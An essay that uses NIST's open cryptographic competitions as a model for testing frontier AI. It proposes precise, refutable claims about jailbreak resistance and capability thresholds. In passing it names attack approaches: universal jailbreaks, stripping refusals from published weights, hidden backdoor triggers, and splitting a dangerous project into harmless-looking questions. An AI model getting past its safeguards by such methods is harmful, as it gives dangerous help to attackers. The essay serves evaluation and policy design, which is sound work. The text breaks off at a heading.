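# NIST's cryptographic competitions as a model for testing frontier AI

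## What NIST's competitions test and what AI red-teaming tests

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, sets the cryptographic standards that federal agencies use to protect sensitive but unclassified information. Much of the private sector follows them by choice. Since 1997 NIST has chosen several of its most important algorithms through open competitions. Designers from any country can submit an algorithm, NIST publishes every submission that meets the entry rules, and cryptographers spend years trying to break the published algorithms. The AES cipher, the SHA-3 hash function and the first general-purpose public-key standards meant to withstand quantum computers were all chosen this way.

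NIST held its first competition to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES had been the federal government's standard encryption method since 1977, according to the NIST conference report *First Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) Candidate Conference* (1999). NIST ran the competition in public largely because many cryptographers distrusted the closed process that had produced DES.

People who test frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and whether its protections hold up against a determined user. Like NIST, they rely on attackers to find out, but much of their work is private. NIST's competitions are a long-running example of open adversarial evaluation, in which the target is public, anyone may attack it, and the attacks become public too.

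### Four kinds of algorithm, and what "128-bit security" means

A block cipher uses a secret key to scramble data one fixed-size block at a time, and the same key unscrambles it. AES takes blocks of 128 bits and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) describes how the winning design, Rijndael, works. Rijndael lays the block out as a grid of bytes. It then swaps each byte for another from a fixed table, shifts the rows, mixes the columns and blends in material derived from the key. With a 128-bit key, it performs these steps ten times, skipping the column mixing the last time. Cryptographers call each repetition a round. NIST also calls each stage of a competition a round, so this section calls the first a cipher round and the second an evaluation round.

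A hash function needs no key. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which serves as the file's fingerprint because changing the file changes the string. An attacker wins by finding a collision, which is two different files with the same fingerprint. An advance in finding collisions led to the SHA-3 competition. According to *Third-Round Report of the SHA-3 Cryptographic Hash Algorithm Competition* (Chang, Perlner and colleagues, 2012), a new attack had raised serious doubts about using SHA-1, then a government standard, for digital signatures and other purposes that depend on collisions being too hard to find.

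Digital signatures and key establishment both use a pair of keys, one private and one public. The holder of the private key signs a document, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. NIST asks that forgery stay infeasible even for an attacker who can obtain valid signatures on other messages of their choice. A key-establishment scheme lets two computers agree on a secret over a line that others can read, and they then typically use that secret as the key to a block cipher. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) explains that these two kinds need replacing because many of the schemes in use depend on problems, such as factoring large numbers, that a large quantum computer could solve. Such a computer would weaken block ciphers and hash functions much less.

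How hard should an attack be? Someone with no insight into a cipher can always try every key. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, roughly 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each testing a trillion keys a second, would need about 11 billion years to get through them all, which is not far short of the age of the universe. When designers claim 128-bit security, they claim that no attack does the job in fewer than about 2^128 operations. That figure is the algorithm's security level. (For hash functions the arithmetic differs: collisions in an n-bit fingerprint turn up after about 2^(n/2) attempts, so 128-bit security against them takes a fingerprint of 256 bits.)

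Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat an algorithm faster than its designers claim is possible. Any attack that does this counts as a break, even if nobody could carry it out. An attack on AES that took 2^100 operations would be a major break, although a billion machines, each performing a trillion operations per second, would need about 40 years to complete it.

### How one evaluation round runs

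NIST's call for additional signature schemes is a good one to trace because *Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) gives dates for every stage.

In July 2022, NIST announced plans to call for new signature schemes, and in September it published rules for what a submission had to contain and how NIST would compare the entries. The agency already had two signature schemes based on structured lattices and wanted more mathematical variety, so a new lattice scheme would have to beat both by a wide margin on some measure of performance. In earlier competitions, NIST also invited criticism of the rules. It held a public workshop on the AES criteria in April 1997, and it published draft requirements for SHA-3 in January 2007 and revised them before the formal call that November.

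Designers submitted 50 packages by the June 1, 2023 deadline. Each needed a written specification, working code in both a plain and an optimized version, statements about patents, and known-answer tests, which pair inputs with the outputs a correct program must give. Submitters also had to list the attacks they knew of and estimate how much work each would take. NIST accepted 40 packages as candidates. At this stage it checked only whether a package was complete and proper, not whether the design was secure or fast, so a weak design could be accepted and its weaknesses left for the public to find.

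In July 2023 NIST posted the 40 packages online and opened the comment period. From then on, anyone could attack any candidate without a contract or permission. Comments in such a period come as a mixture of formal papers, emails and letters. Nechvatal and colleagues report that during the second evaluation round of the AES competition, NIST received 136 sets of public comments on the five finalists, along with 37 papers for the conference that closed the period. NIST put all of them on its website, posting the conference papers several weeks ahead so that people could come prepared to argue.

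NIST's competitions typically include a conference. In April 2024, the signature teams presented posters on their candidates in Rockville, Maryland. Such meetings can directly affect the outcome. Nearly two hundred cryptographers met in Rome in March 1999, and IEEE's *Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference (AES2)* (1999) gives the meeting's main purpose as advising NIST on which AES candidates to keep.

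But NIST makes the decision itself. In October 2024 it cut the 40 signature candidates to 14 and published a report explaining why. It weighed security first, then cost and performance, then features such as flexibility and simplicity of design, using both its own analysis and that of outsiders. The round took 25 months from the published call to the cut, and the candidates were open to attack for 15 of those months.

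The remaining teams may then make limited changes to their submissions before the next evaluation round. After the last round, NIST drafts a standard, takes comments on it and issues the final text as a Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS). For AES, this took from October 2, 2000, when NIST selected Rijndael, to November 26, 2001, according to NIST's *AES Development*.

### AES, SHA-3 and the post-quantum process in numbers

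The AES and SHA-3 competitions are over. The post-quantum effort, which NIST calls a "competition-like process", has produced standards and is still going. *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) brings the main post-quantum count up to March 2025, and the rest comes from NIST's earlier reports.

| Competition | Dates | Candidates accepted | Survivors of each evaluation round | Resulting standards |
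|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES (block cipher) | 1997–2001 | 15 | First: 5. Second: 1 (Rijndael) | FIPS 197 (2001) |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2007–2015 | 51, from 64 submitted | First: 14. Second: 5. Third: 1 (Keccak) | FIPS 202 (2015) |
| Post-quantum, main process (key establishment and signatures) | 2016 onward | 69, from 82 submitted | First: 26. Second: 15 (7 finalists, 8 alternates). Third: 4 selected, 4 kept for more study. Fourth: 1 of those 4 (HQC) | FIPS 203 (ML-KEM, from Kyber), FIPS 204 (ML-DSA, from Dilithium) and FIPS 205 (SLH-DSA, from SPHINCS+), all 2024; standards for Falcon and HQC to follow |
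| Post-quantum, additional signatures | 2022 onward | 40, from 50 submitted | First: 14. Second: 9, of which 8 remain. Third: under way | None yet |

The last row changed twice in 2026. On May 14, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST named nine signature schemes that would advance to the third round. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) explain the choices in an accompanying report. On July 29, the designers of HAWK, one of the nine, withdrew it after confirming an attack (The Hacker News, 2026). NIST expects the third round to take about two years and plans a conference for 2027 (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). A standard is therefore unlikely before the middle of 2028, about six years after NIST first announced the call.

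After NIST chooses a winner, it still has to write the standard, which can take years. It named Keccak the winner in October 2012 and issued the SHA-3 standard in August 2015 (Route Fifty, *NIST issues SHA-3 cryptographic hash standard*, 2015). It selected Falcon in July 2022, but four years later *Falcon without floating-point* (Prest, 2026) still described FIPS 206, the document that will contain Falcon, as a future standard. NIST selected HQC in March 2025 and expected to have a draft standard in about a year, but in October 2026 it still listed the standard as under development (Bureaucracy Times, *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built*, 2026).

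Some candidates were eliminated by attacks, but others lost because a rival was faster, simpler, or had drawn more analysis, so the shrinking numbers are not a count of broken algorithms. Chang and colleagues wrote that any of the five SHA-3 finalists would have been acceptable, and that no published attack threatened the practical security of any of them. NIST could turn down a good design because it had four others that could serve the same purpose.

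### Red-teaming and its two kinds of test

AI red-teaming means deliberately trying to make an AI system behave harmfully or to get past its protections. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, traces the name to Cold War military simulations in which red stood for the enemy. Computer security professionals adopted the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them. AI red-teaming drew wide public attention in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON. Thousands of attendees signed up to test eight language models, mostly by typing requests meant to make them misbehave, for example by revealing a fake credit card number.

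That year, CSET called this a narrow use of "red-teaming". Typing clever requests is more like stress-testing a product than breaking into one, and this use of the term leaves out attacks such as stealing the model or tampering with it so that a hidden trigger changes its behavior. CSET also warned that organizations would keep using the term to mean different things, so people would learn little about a model's safety or security from hearing that it had been red-teamed.

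That warning applies especially to confusing two tests that are both called red-teaming. The first is a safeguard test. A safeguard is a protection meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training that teaches it to refuse certain requests or a filter that screens requests before they reach the model. The tester plays a hostile user and looks for a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to help anyway. The test produces a set of inputs that worked or, if none did, a record of how much effort went into the search.

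Testers run dangerous-capability tests to find out what a model could do if nothing stopped it, such as whether it could give serious help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. They might compare beginners who have the model with beginners who have only a search engine, or put the model in a practice network and see whether it can break into the machines. They want to see the model's best performance, so they may use a version without safeguards, supply it with tools and let it try many times.

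If a model refuses to tell a tester how to make a nerve agent, a safeguard test has shown that the protection held on that attempt. In a dangerous-capability test, the same refusal is almost no evidence, because the model may still know the answer. A developer who learns of a jailbreak can retrain the model or add a filter, much as a software company patches a bug. A model's ability to design a pathogen is harder to fix, because removing it may also remove the general knowledge of biology that makes the model useful. The developer's usual options are to strengthen the safeguards, limit access to approved users, or not release the model.

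A decision about release generally needs results from tests of both the model's capabilities and its safeguards. A jailbreak matters little to the decision if the model has no dangerous capabilities, but the safeguards become critical if those capabilities are substantial. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anyone who downloads them can train the model to stop refusing and run it without filters, so the decision has to rest mostly on the capability test.

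Developers do much of this testing themselves, before and after release. Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models. CAISI is part of NIST but separate from the division that runs the cryptographic competitions. Outside firms and nonprofit groups test models too, often by agreement with the developer, who decides what they may see.

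The safeguard test looks more like cryptanalysis than the dangerous-capability test does. An attacker tries to defeat a defense that someone has built, and one successful attack shows that the defense can fail. The dangerous-capability test has no defense to defeat, and a full record of a positive result may itself contain the harmful instructions. Neither test has a field of interchangeable candidates, as the SHA-3 competition did, or a set figure, such as 2^128 operations, that a successful attack must come in under.

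## Stating a claim that an attacker can refute

Before anyone can break an algorithm, someone has to say what it should withstand, and NIST gives that job to the designer. In *Announcing Request for Candidate Algorithm Nominations for the Advanced Encryption Standard* (1997), which opened the AES competition, NIST told designers to state the security level they expected for each required combination of key size and block size. Designers also had to list any weak keys or say that they knew of none.

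NIST named four factors for judging an algorithm's security. The first was its actual security compared with that of its rivals at the same key and block size. The second was how well an observer could distinguish its output from a random permutation of the input blocks, and the third was whether its mathematical basis was sound. The fourth was anything else the public raised, including any attack showing that the algorithm was weaker than its submitter had claimed.

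The last factor makes the designer's own number the target, since any attack that takes less work than that number refutes the claim. A designer could reduce this risk by claiming less security, but the candidate would then look weak beside the others.

The random-permutation factor can also be turned into a precise test, of a kind cryptographers call an attack game. A sealed box contains either the cipher with a secret random key or a random one-to-one scrambling of 128-bit blocks. The attacker feeds in blocks, reads what comes out and guesses which is inside. The cipher fails if the attacker can guess right noticeably more than half the time with much less work than trying every key. Nobody has a comparable test for sound mathematics, so NIST had to rely on judgment for that factor.

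NIST planned to review outsiders' cryptanalysis of the AES candidates rather than do its own. Outsiders therefore had to be able to tell from the published claim what would count as a successful attack.

### Five categories for post-quantum algorithms

For the post-quantum algorithms, NIST defined five security categories instead of stating security as an exact number of bits. It based each category on a comparison with attacks on algorithms that cryptographers already understood well. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)*, part of the post-quantum call, gives two reasons for avoiding exact numbers: researchers might discover new quantum algorithms, and nobody could predict the cost, speed or memory of future quantum computers.

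| Category | Any attack must cost at least about as much as | NIST's estimate of that cost on ordinary computers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finding an AES key of 128 bits | 2^143 gates |
| 2 | finding a collision in SHA3-256 | 2^146 gates |
| 3 | finding an AES key of 192 bits | 2^207 gates |
| 4 | finding a collision in SHA3-384 | 2^210 gates |
| 5 | finding an AES key of 256 bits | 2^272 gates |

A gate is one basic logic operation. The first figure is 2^143 rather than 2^128 because NIST estimated that testing a single key takes about 2^15 (roughly 33,000) gates. For quantum attacks, NIST suggested a cap on how many gates can run one after another, because the faster quantum method for searching keys needs a very long unbroken computation. With a cap of 2^64, which NIST estimated was about as many gates as a conventional computer could run serially in a decade, finding a 128-bit AES key would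 take about 2^106 quantum gates.

An algorithm belongs in a category only if every attack on it requires at least as many resources as the benchmark, on every measure that NIST considers relevant to practical security. An attacker can therefore refute a claimed category with an attack that requires fewer resources on just one of those measures. But NIST left the list of measures open and invited advice on it, so experts can agree on how an attack works and still disagree about whether it counts as a break. NIST asked designers to assign a category to each version of their algorithm and to be somewhat conservative in doing so.

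### Forging a signature, step by step

The categories set how much work an attack may take, and an attack game sets what the attack has to achieve. For digital signatures, NIST chose a game with the formal name "existential unforgeability under adaptive chosen-message attack". It goes like this:

1. A referee generates a pair of keys, gives the attacker the public key and keeps the private one. The attacker also has the full specification of the scheme.
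2. The attacker picks a message, and the referee signs it and hands back the signature. The attacker can do this again and again, choosing each message in light of all the earlier signatures. NIST suggested allowing for up to 2^64 of them.
3. The attacker hands over one message with one signature.
4. The referee runs the scheme's public verification program. The attacker wins if the program accepts the signature and the referee never signed that message in step 2.

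These terms are generous to the attacker. A computer that signed a billion messages a second would need about 585 years to produce 2^64 signatures. The forged message can be gibberish, so a scheme fails even if the attacker can't control the message's content. But the attacker can't win by producing a second valid signature on a message the referee has already signed, or by stealing the private key from the referee's computer.

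For general-purpose key establishment, NIST defined security using a game in which the attacker can have up to 2^64 chosen ciphertexts decrypted. NIST said its security definitions specified what it would consider a relevant attack. It did not require designers to prove that their schemes met the definitions, though it would take a proof into account. A designer could therefore submit a scheme with a precise but unproven security claim and leave others to look for a counterexample.

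### The mistake about AES and timing

These games model an algorithm as a mathematical object, but a real cipher runs on a processor and takes measurable time. NIST made a claim about this timing that turned out to be false.

In explaining why NIST chose Rijndael, Nechvatal and colleagues rated how easily programmers could protect each basic operation in the five finalists from an attacker who measures running times. They described table lookup as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". Rijndael uses table lookups and other operations that they rated easy to protect, so they considered it one of the easiest finalists to defend. They warned that a particular program might lack a defense even when one is possible.

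They had overlooked the cache, a small, fast memory in which the processor keeps recently used data. *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009) gives typical read times of about 0.3 nanoseconds for the fastest cache and 50 to 150 nanoseconds for main memory. Fast AES software looks up entries in precomputed tables. In the first cipher round, it combines a byte of the message with a byte of the key and uses the result as the position to look up. An attacker who knows the message and can tell which part of the table the software read therefore learns something about the key.

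In one version of the attack, Tromer and colleagues filled the cache with their own data, triggered an encryption and timed how long their data took to read back. Slow reads showed where AES had pushed their data out. They used a program with no special privileges to recover the full key from Linux's disk encryption, with 800 writes, 65 milliseconds of measurement and three seconds of analysis.

*Cache-Collision Timing Attacks Against AES*, by Bonneau and Mironov, describes an attack that needed only the time each encryption took. Under the best conditions, it recovered a full 128-bit key from 2^13 (about 8,000) timings. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein had published a less robust attack in 2005. It needed about 2^27.5 timings, and Bonneau and Mironov found that small changes in what else the computer was running could make it fail.

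AES kept its claimed security level despite these attacks, because they exploited the software and the processor rather than a flaw in the cipher's mathematics. NIST erred by describing table lookup as safe in general, without naming a processor or saying what an attacker could measure. Testers could have tried to refute a claim about a particular program on a particular machine. Tromer and colleagues note that other researchers had already suggested in 1998 that attacks based on cache behavior might be possible, two years before NIST chose the cipher.

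They also point out that Rijndael's speed, a major reason for its selection, came from the table-based software they attacked. A version without tables would resist their attack but run slowly. In *AES timing variability at a glance*, Bernstein measured common AES programs on several kinds of processor and found that their running times varied with the data. He concluded that the claim that AES lookups could easily run in constant time "was, and is, incorrect".

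AI developers can make the same kind of mistake. If testers try a model only through a filtered chat window, their result applies to that product and may not hold when a customer connects the same model to other software. The claim therefore has to specify which setup they tested.

### SHA-3 and the 2^512 requirement

NIST's requirement for SHA-3 was precise but higher than anyone needed. The dispute was over preimage attacks, in which the attacker is given a fingerprint and has to find any file that produces it. With an ideal hash function and an n-bit fingerprint, this takes about 2^n attempts, compared with 2^(n/2) for a collision. NIST asked candidates to reach both figures, so the version with a 512-bit fingerprint had to withstand preimage attacks of up to 2^512 operations, although a collision would take only 2^256.

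The Keccak team's *Yes, this is Keccak!* (2013) explains why requiring 2^512 security against preimages slowed the winning function. A conventional hash function designed to withstand 2^256 operations of collision search automatically withstands 2^512 operations of preimage search. Keccak, by contrast, scrambles an internal state of 1,600 bits and reserves part of it, which the message never enters directly. The size of the reserved part is called the capacity, and a capacity of c bits protects against attacks of up to about 2^(c/2) operations.

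The designers had to reserve 1,024 bits to reach the 2^512 goal, which left 576 bits for the message at each step. Reserving 512 bits would have let each step take in 1,088 bits of the message, nearly twice as many, and attacks would still have needed about 2^256 operations. The Keccak team wrote that the requirement wasted resources and that they had met it to avoid disqualification. Bernstein has called the 2^512 goal useless and says it made SHA-3 considerably larger and slower than necessary.

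NIST tried to fix this after the competition. In February 2013, four months after naming Keccak the winner, it discussed lower capacities with the designers, then proposed capacities of 256 bits for the two shorter versions of SHA-3 and 512 bits for the two longer ones. This would have reduced preimage resistance from 2^512 to 2^256 for SHA3-512, and from 2^256 to 2^128 for SHA3-256.

Objections grew that autumn, soon after newspapers reported that the National Security Agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. In a reader comment on the blog post *Will Keccak = SHA-3?* (2013), Nicholas Weaver wrote that people trusted AES partly because NIST had adopted Rijndael unmodified, and that changing the SHA-3 winner would betray the process. Others thought the change would be unfair to the losing candidates. Watson Ladd, in a message that appears in *SHA-3 FIPS-202* (Pintér, 2015), recalled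 that NIST had eliminated CubeHash for insufficient preimage resistance. Bernstein (2017), who had designed CubeHash, complained that NIST had demanded 2^256 preimage security for SHA3-256 throughout the competition, then suddenly proposed 2^128 for a 1.2× speedup.

NIST's defenders denied that the change was sudden or secret. Kelsey (2013), in *Sha3*, pointed out that NIST had been presenting its plans for six months and had put the slides online. NIST's *SHA-3 Standardization* lists five talks between February and August of that year. The Keccak team said that the proposal left the algorithm's internal workings alone and changed only a setting that they had always meant to be adjustable. They considered a security level of 2^128 "rock-solid" and claims above 2^256 meaningless. Zooko (2013) criticized the lower capacities in *my comment to NIST about reducing capacity in SHA-3*, but said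 he did not believe that NIST had a secret agenda.

The designers then offered a compromise, a capacity of 512 bits for all four versions, which would have kept SHA3-256 at 2^256. NIST instead returned to the original capacities. *Some notes on SHA-3* (2014) attributes the reversal to the negative feedback.

I side with NIST on the engineering. Nobody can carry out 2^256 operations, so users of SHA3-512 would have lost no practical security.

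The objection about fairness was harder to answer. Designers had spent five years building to the old requirement, and some might have entered faster functions under the new one. NIST could have avoided the argument by asking in 2007 what security users needed, instead of carrying over the security levels of an ideal hash function.

AI developers face the same problem when they revise a danger threshold after seeing a model's results. The revision may be sensible, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the developers made it for good reasons or for their own convenience.

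### What AI developers claim

AI developers make their claims mainly in safety frameworks and system cards. A safety framework lists the capabilities a developer considers dangerous and describes what the developer will do if a model has them. A system card contains test results for a particular model. For any claim in either document, it helps to ask what observation would disprove it.

One common claim is that testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets past the safeguards on many different harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reported this for a model protected by filters. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the target questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would.

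Taken literally, this statement describes a completed search, so it would still be true if someone found a universal jailbreak the next day. Readers are more likely to take it as a prediction that jailbreaks are hard to find. An attacker can refute such a prediction once it specifies the type of attacker and a limit on effort, such as one skilled person working for 100 hours. The 3,000-hour total doesn't provide these details, because it could mean ten people working for 300 hours each or 300 people working for ten. The comparison with an unprotected model is more useful because it gives graders a benchmark, as AES does in NIST's categories.

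Developers also claim that a model falls below a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets the "High" threshold for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to the tools available in 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Nobody can responsibly test directly whether novices can make a weapon, so testers use substitutes such as written questions or harmless laboratory work. The framework's definition also includes no numerical cutoff for "meaningful". A developer could make the claim refutable by announcing beforehand that it will consider the threshold crossed if, say, novices with the model complete a specified harmless procedure 20 percentage points more often than novices without it.

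Sometimes a developer says only that it cannot rule out a danger. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter tier of protections without having determined that the model had reached the threshold for them. This caution is reasonable, but it gives an attacker nothing to refute, because showing that the model is dangerous would only confirm the worry.

Anyone with the prompts and the same version of the model can easily check a refusal rate, such as 99% on a set of harmful prompts. But the rate is little evidence of how well the model resists a determined attacker, because the prompts are fixed in advance. In the signature game, the attacker chooses each message after seeing the previous answers.

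### Rewriting one claim

A developer might claim that "the model refuses to help with biological weapons". If a tester gets the model to explain how a disease spreads, the developer can reply that the same explanation is in textbooks. If the tester gets something worse after a thousand attempts, the developer can reply that no real user would be so persistent. They cannot settle the argument because the claim does not specify what counts as help or how hard the attacker may try.

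The signature game shows which details are missing. The figures in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Part of the claim | Forging a signature | Getting help with biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The published scheme and a public key | One dated version of the model, with the filters that customers get |
| Access | Signatures on up to 2^64 chosen messages | Ordinary paid accounts and a description of the safeguards, but no access to the weights and no retraining |
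| Budget | Less than the cost of finding a 128-bit AES key (category 1) | 200 hours for a team of up to four, and 50,000 requests |
| Forbidden tasks | Signing any message the referee has not signed | Answering 20 questions that specialists chose because the answers would help a novice past a difficult step |
| Grader | The verification program | Two biologists who score answers separately, using a guide written beforehand |
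| Winning condition | One forgery that the program accepts | One method that gets adequate answers to at least 15 of the questions, and does so again when the organizers repeat it |

An answer is adequate if it scores at least 80% as high as the same model's answer with its safeguards removed. The claim is then: "No team of up to four people with ordinary accounts, 200 hours and 50,000 requests will find one method that gets adequate answers to 15 of these 20 questions." A team that finds such a method within those limits refutes the claim, and the developer cannot object afterward that the team used too much effort.

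Several of these details prevent disputes. Organizers should drop any question that the unprotected model answers badly, since otherwise they would credit the safeguards for the model's lack of knowledge. They need to repeat a successful method because a model can answer the same request differently each time. The budget limits requests as well as hours because software can send thousands of requests without anyone present. For the same reason, organizers should specify whether a team may use other AI models to search for jailbreaks.

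The developer needs a second claim, about usefulness, because a model that refused every request would pass this test, just as nobody could forge a signature in a scheme that rejected all signatures. NIST excludes such schemes by requiring working code and known-answer tests. The developer could promise that the model will refuse at most 1% of a set of legitimate biology questions.

Even then, much of the claim depends on human judgment. Anyone can run a signature verification program and get the same result, but two biologists may disagree about how much an answer would help a novice. The 20 questions represent a much larger set of dangerous ones, and specialists have to choose them without a formal definition of harm. An attacker might also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, none of which is on the list. Developers can train against the list if the organizers publish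 it, but outsiders cannot judge its quality if it stays secret.

Refuting a narrow claim about 20 questions can also refute the broad claim the public cares about, that the model refuses to help with weapons. If a team with ordinary accounts gets good answers to 15 questions that specialists consider dangerous, both claims are false. If the narrow claim survives, that is weaker evidence for the broad one, because the attackers may have missed a weakness or the list of questions may not cover it. NIST's signature game is narrow in the same way. It leaves out timing attacks and stolen keys, but a scheme that an attacker can beat in the game is still unfit for general use.

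NIST also allowed for problems that its definitions missed. In the AES call, it promised to consider other security factors that the public raised. In the post-quantum call, it listed resistance to misuse as desirable "although ill-defined", and asked that schemes not fail catastrophically because of a single coding error. Organizers of an AI test could likewise accept reports of harmful behavior that falls outside the winning condition and record them separately from refutations of the claim.

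## Deciding how much of the target to publish

NIST published each candidate's full design because attackers can't refute a precise claim about an algorithm they aren't allowed to examine. Kerckhoffs's principle of 1883, which cryptographers often cite to defend this practice, is about how to design a cipher and doesn't by itself justify publishing one.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed six rules for military ciphers. The second was that a system must not require secrecy, so that an enemy could steal it without causing trouble. In the modern version, security must lie only in the choice of keys, and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

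Every device that runs a cipher contains its design, so an enemy who captures one device can learn the design, and the owners then have to replace it in all the others. A key is short, few people hold it, and they can change it quickly. Petitcolas draws the general lesson that any secret in a security system may leak, so the system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

This principle does not require publication. An army can design a cipher on the assumption that the enemy has a copy and still keep the design secret. The argument for publishing is a weaker claim, that more reviewers find more mistakes. This can be false in a given case, because a published design may attract no competent reviewers, and a few well-informed experts may find more mistakes than the public does. The histories of DES, Skipjack and Dual EC DRBG are evidence about this claim.

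### What designers had to hand over

An AES submission contained much the same items as the signature packages of 2023: a specification, plain and optimized code, test values and the designer's own analysis of known attacks. NIST refused classified and proprietary submissions. Some participants at the 1997 workshop wanted to keep their fastest code proprietary. Smid, who led the AES work at NIST, recalls in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (2021) that refusing this request seemed the best way to keep the process transparent.

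The test values had to exercise every entry in any lookup table. They had to include intermediate results, such as the output of each cipher round, so that outsiders who wrote their own version could find the step where it went wrong. Designers also had to list published work on the algorithm's security.

NIST only "strongly encouraged" designers to explain their choices. It also asked them to argue, as far as they could, that the algorithm had no trapdoor, a hidden weakness that would let its author read other people's messages. IBM generated the substitution table for its candidate, MARS, by running digits of well-known mathematical constants through a hash function. This left much less room to plant a weak table than choosing the entries directly would have.

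Publication produced results quickly. GCN's *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets*, a 2001 trade-press article, reports that cryptographers in the audience at the first AES conference discredited one candidate in about five minutes. NIST later received more than 1,400 pages of comment and analysis, which Edward Roback, who headed its computer security division, called "assistance you couldn't buy".

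For the post-quantum standards, NIST again wanted "unclassified, publicly disclosed" algorithms.

Most developers of frontier models publish much less:

| AES submission | Counterpart for an AI model | What the developer of a closed model usually publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Weights, architecture and the design of the filters | A general description of the safeguards |
| Design rationale | Training data and methods, with the reasons for them | A short summary |
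| Reference code | A copy that outsiders can run | Paid access to a copy on the developer's servers |
| Test values | Recorded answers from a dated version | Benchmark scores and a few sample answers |
| The designer's own cryptanalysis | The developer's own red-teaming | Selected results in a system card |

### DES and its unexplained tables

When NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), began looking for a standard cipher in the 1970s, it already required that security depend only on the secrecy of the key, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. Its first public invitation, in 1973, produced no suitable algorithm. After a second invitation in 1974, IBM submitted the cipher that became DES.

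Few people outside military and intelligence organizations knew much about encryption, so NBS asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to evaluate the cipher. NSA protects the US government's communications and breaks other countries' codes, so it had reasons to want DES strong and reasons to want it weak. It recommended several changes.

NBS published the complete algorithm in 1975, but the public did not learn the reasons for the design of its S-boxes, the fixed substitution tables central to the cipher. At a public workshop, IBM's lead designer, Walter Tuchman, said he had changed the S-boxes to meet a security requirement he had not known about before. Some critics suspected that NSA had weakened them or added a trapdoor.

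The first strong evidence against this suspicion came in 1990, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, then compares the encrypted versions. If a difference appears more often than expected by chance, it gives a clue about the key. DES resisted this attack unusually well, as the best version needed about 2^47 chosen messages, too many to be practical. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, revealed that the team had known of the technique in 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to withstand it. IBM had kept its design criteria secret after discussions with NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful method of attack.

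In *NSA's influence on cryptographic standards*, Bernstein quotes a declassified NSA history that says NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the DES key from 64 bits to 48, and the two compromised on 56. In public, Tuchman had said that NSA "did not dictate a single wire", and NSA's director had called the accusation of tampering totally false. IBM said it chose 56 bits because its engineers wanted the other eight for error checking.

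Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so eight bits make a 256-fold difference. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine that could find a DES key in about four and a half days on average. At the same speed, a 48-bit key would have taken about 25 minutes and a 64-bit key more than three years.

DES therefore shows that secret reviewers do not always do worse work than public ones. IBM and NSA knew about an attack that academics would not publish for another 16 years, and their knowledge made the cipher stronger. Outsiders were right that the key was too short, which they could judge without secret knowledge by estimating the cost of trying every key. But the designers do not seem to have anticipated a second attack, linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. A year later he used it to recover a DES key from 2^43 known messages.

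For well over a decade, the critics could not tell whether the changes to the S-boxes had strengthened or weakened DES. Users of an AI model are in a similar position when its developer says it has strengthened a safeguard without explaining how.

### Skipjack and the five reviewers

In April 1993, the US government announced Skipjack, a classified cipher with an 80-bit key. It planned to put the cipher in a tamper-resistant device called the Clipper Chip. Under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would keep a means for its agents to recover users' keys with a court order.

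Since the public could not examine Skipjack, the government invited five experts, including Tuchman, to do so. In July they reported "no significant risk" that anyone could break it by a shortcut. They also concluded that its strength did not depend on keeping the algorithm secret. The government had classified the design to prevent people from building Skipjack into products without key escrow. As far as the panel could tell, Skipjack therefore satisfied Kerckhoffs's principle without being public. According to Smid, the report changed few minds.

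In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the escrow system. The chip attached a field to each message that the government could use to recover the key, and the receiving chip checked this field with a 16-bit checksum. A user could try random fields until one passed and then send messages that the government couldn't unlock. This took about 65,000 attempts on average. The experts' July report had covered the cipher but not the escrow system. Smid wonders whether a larger group of reviewers would have prevented the flaw.

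The government published Skipjack in June 1998. Within months, Biham, Alex Biryukov and Shamir had developed a new technique that broke a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds slightly faster than trying every key. They did not break the full cipher. NIST eventually disallowed Skipjack for encryption because 80-bit keys had become too short.

The panel's verdict has therefore held up, which shows that private reviewers can be right. But these five had only a few months and could not have been expected to invent the technique that later showed how thin the margin was. They also could not show skeptics the evidence for their conclusion, and private panels reviewing AI models still have this problem.

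### The Dual EC DRBG backdoor

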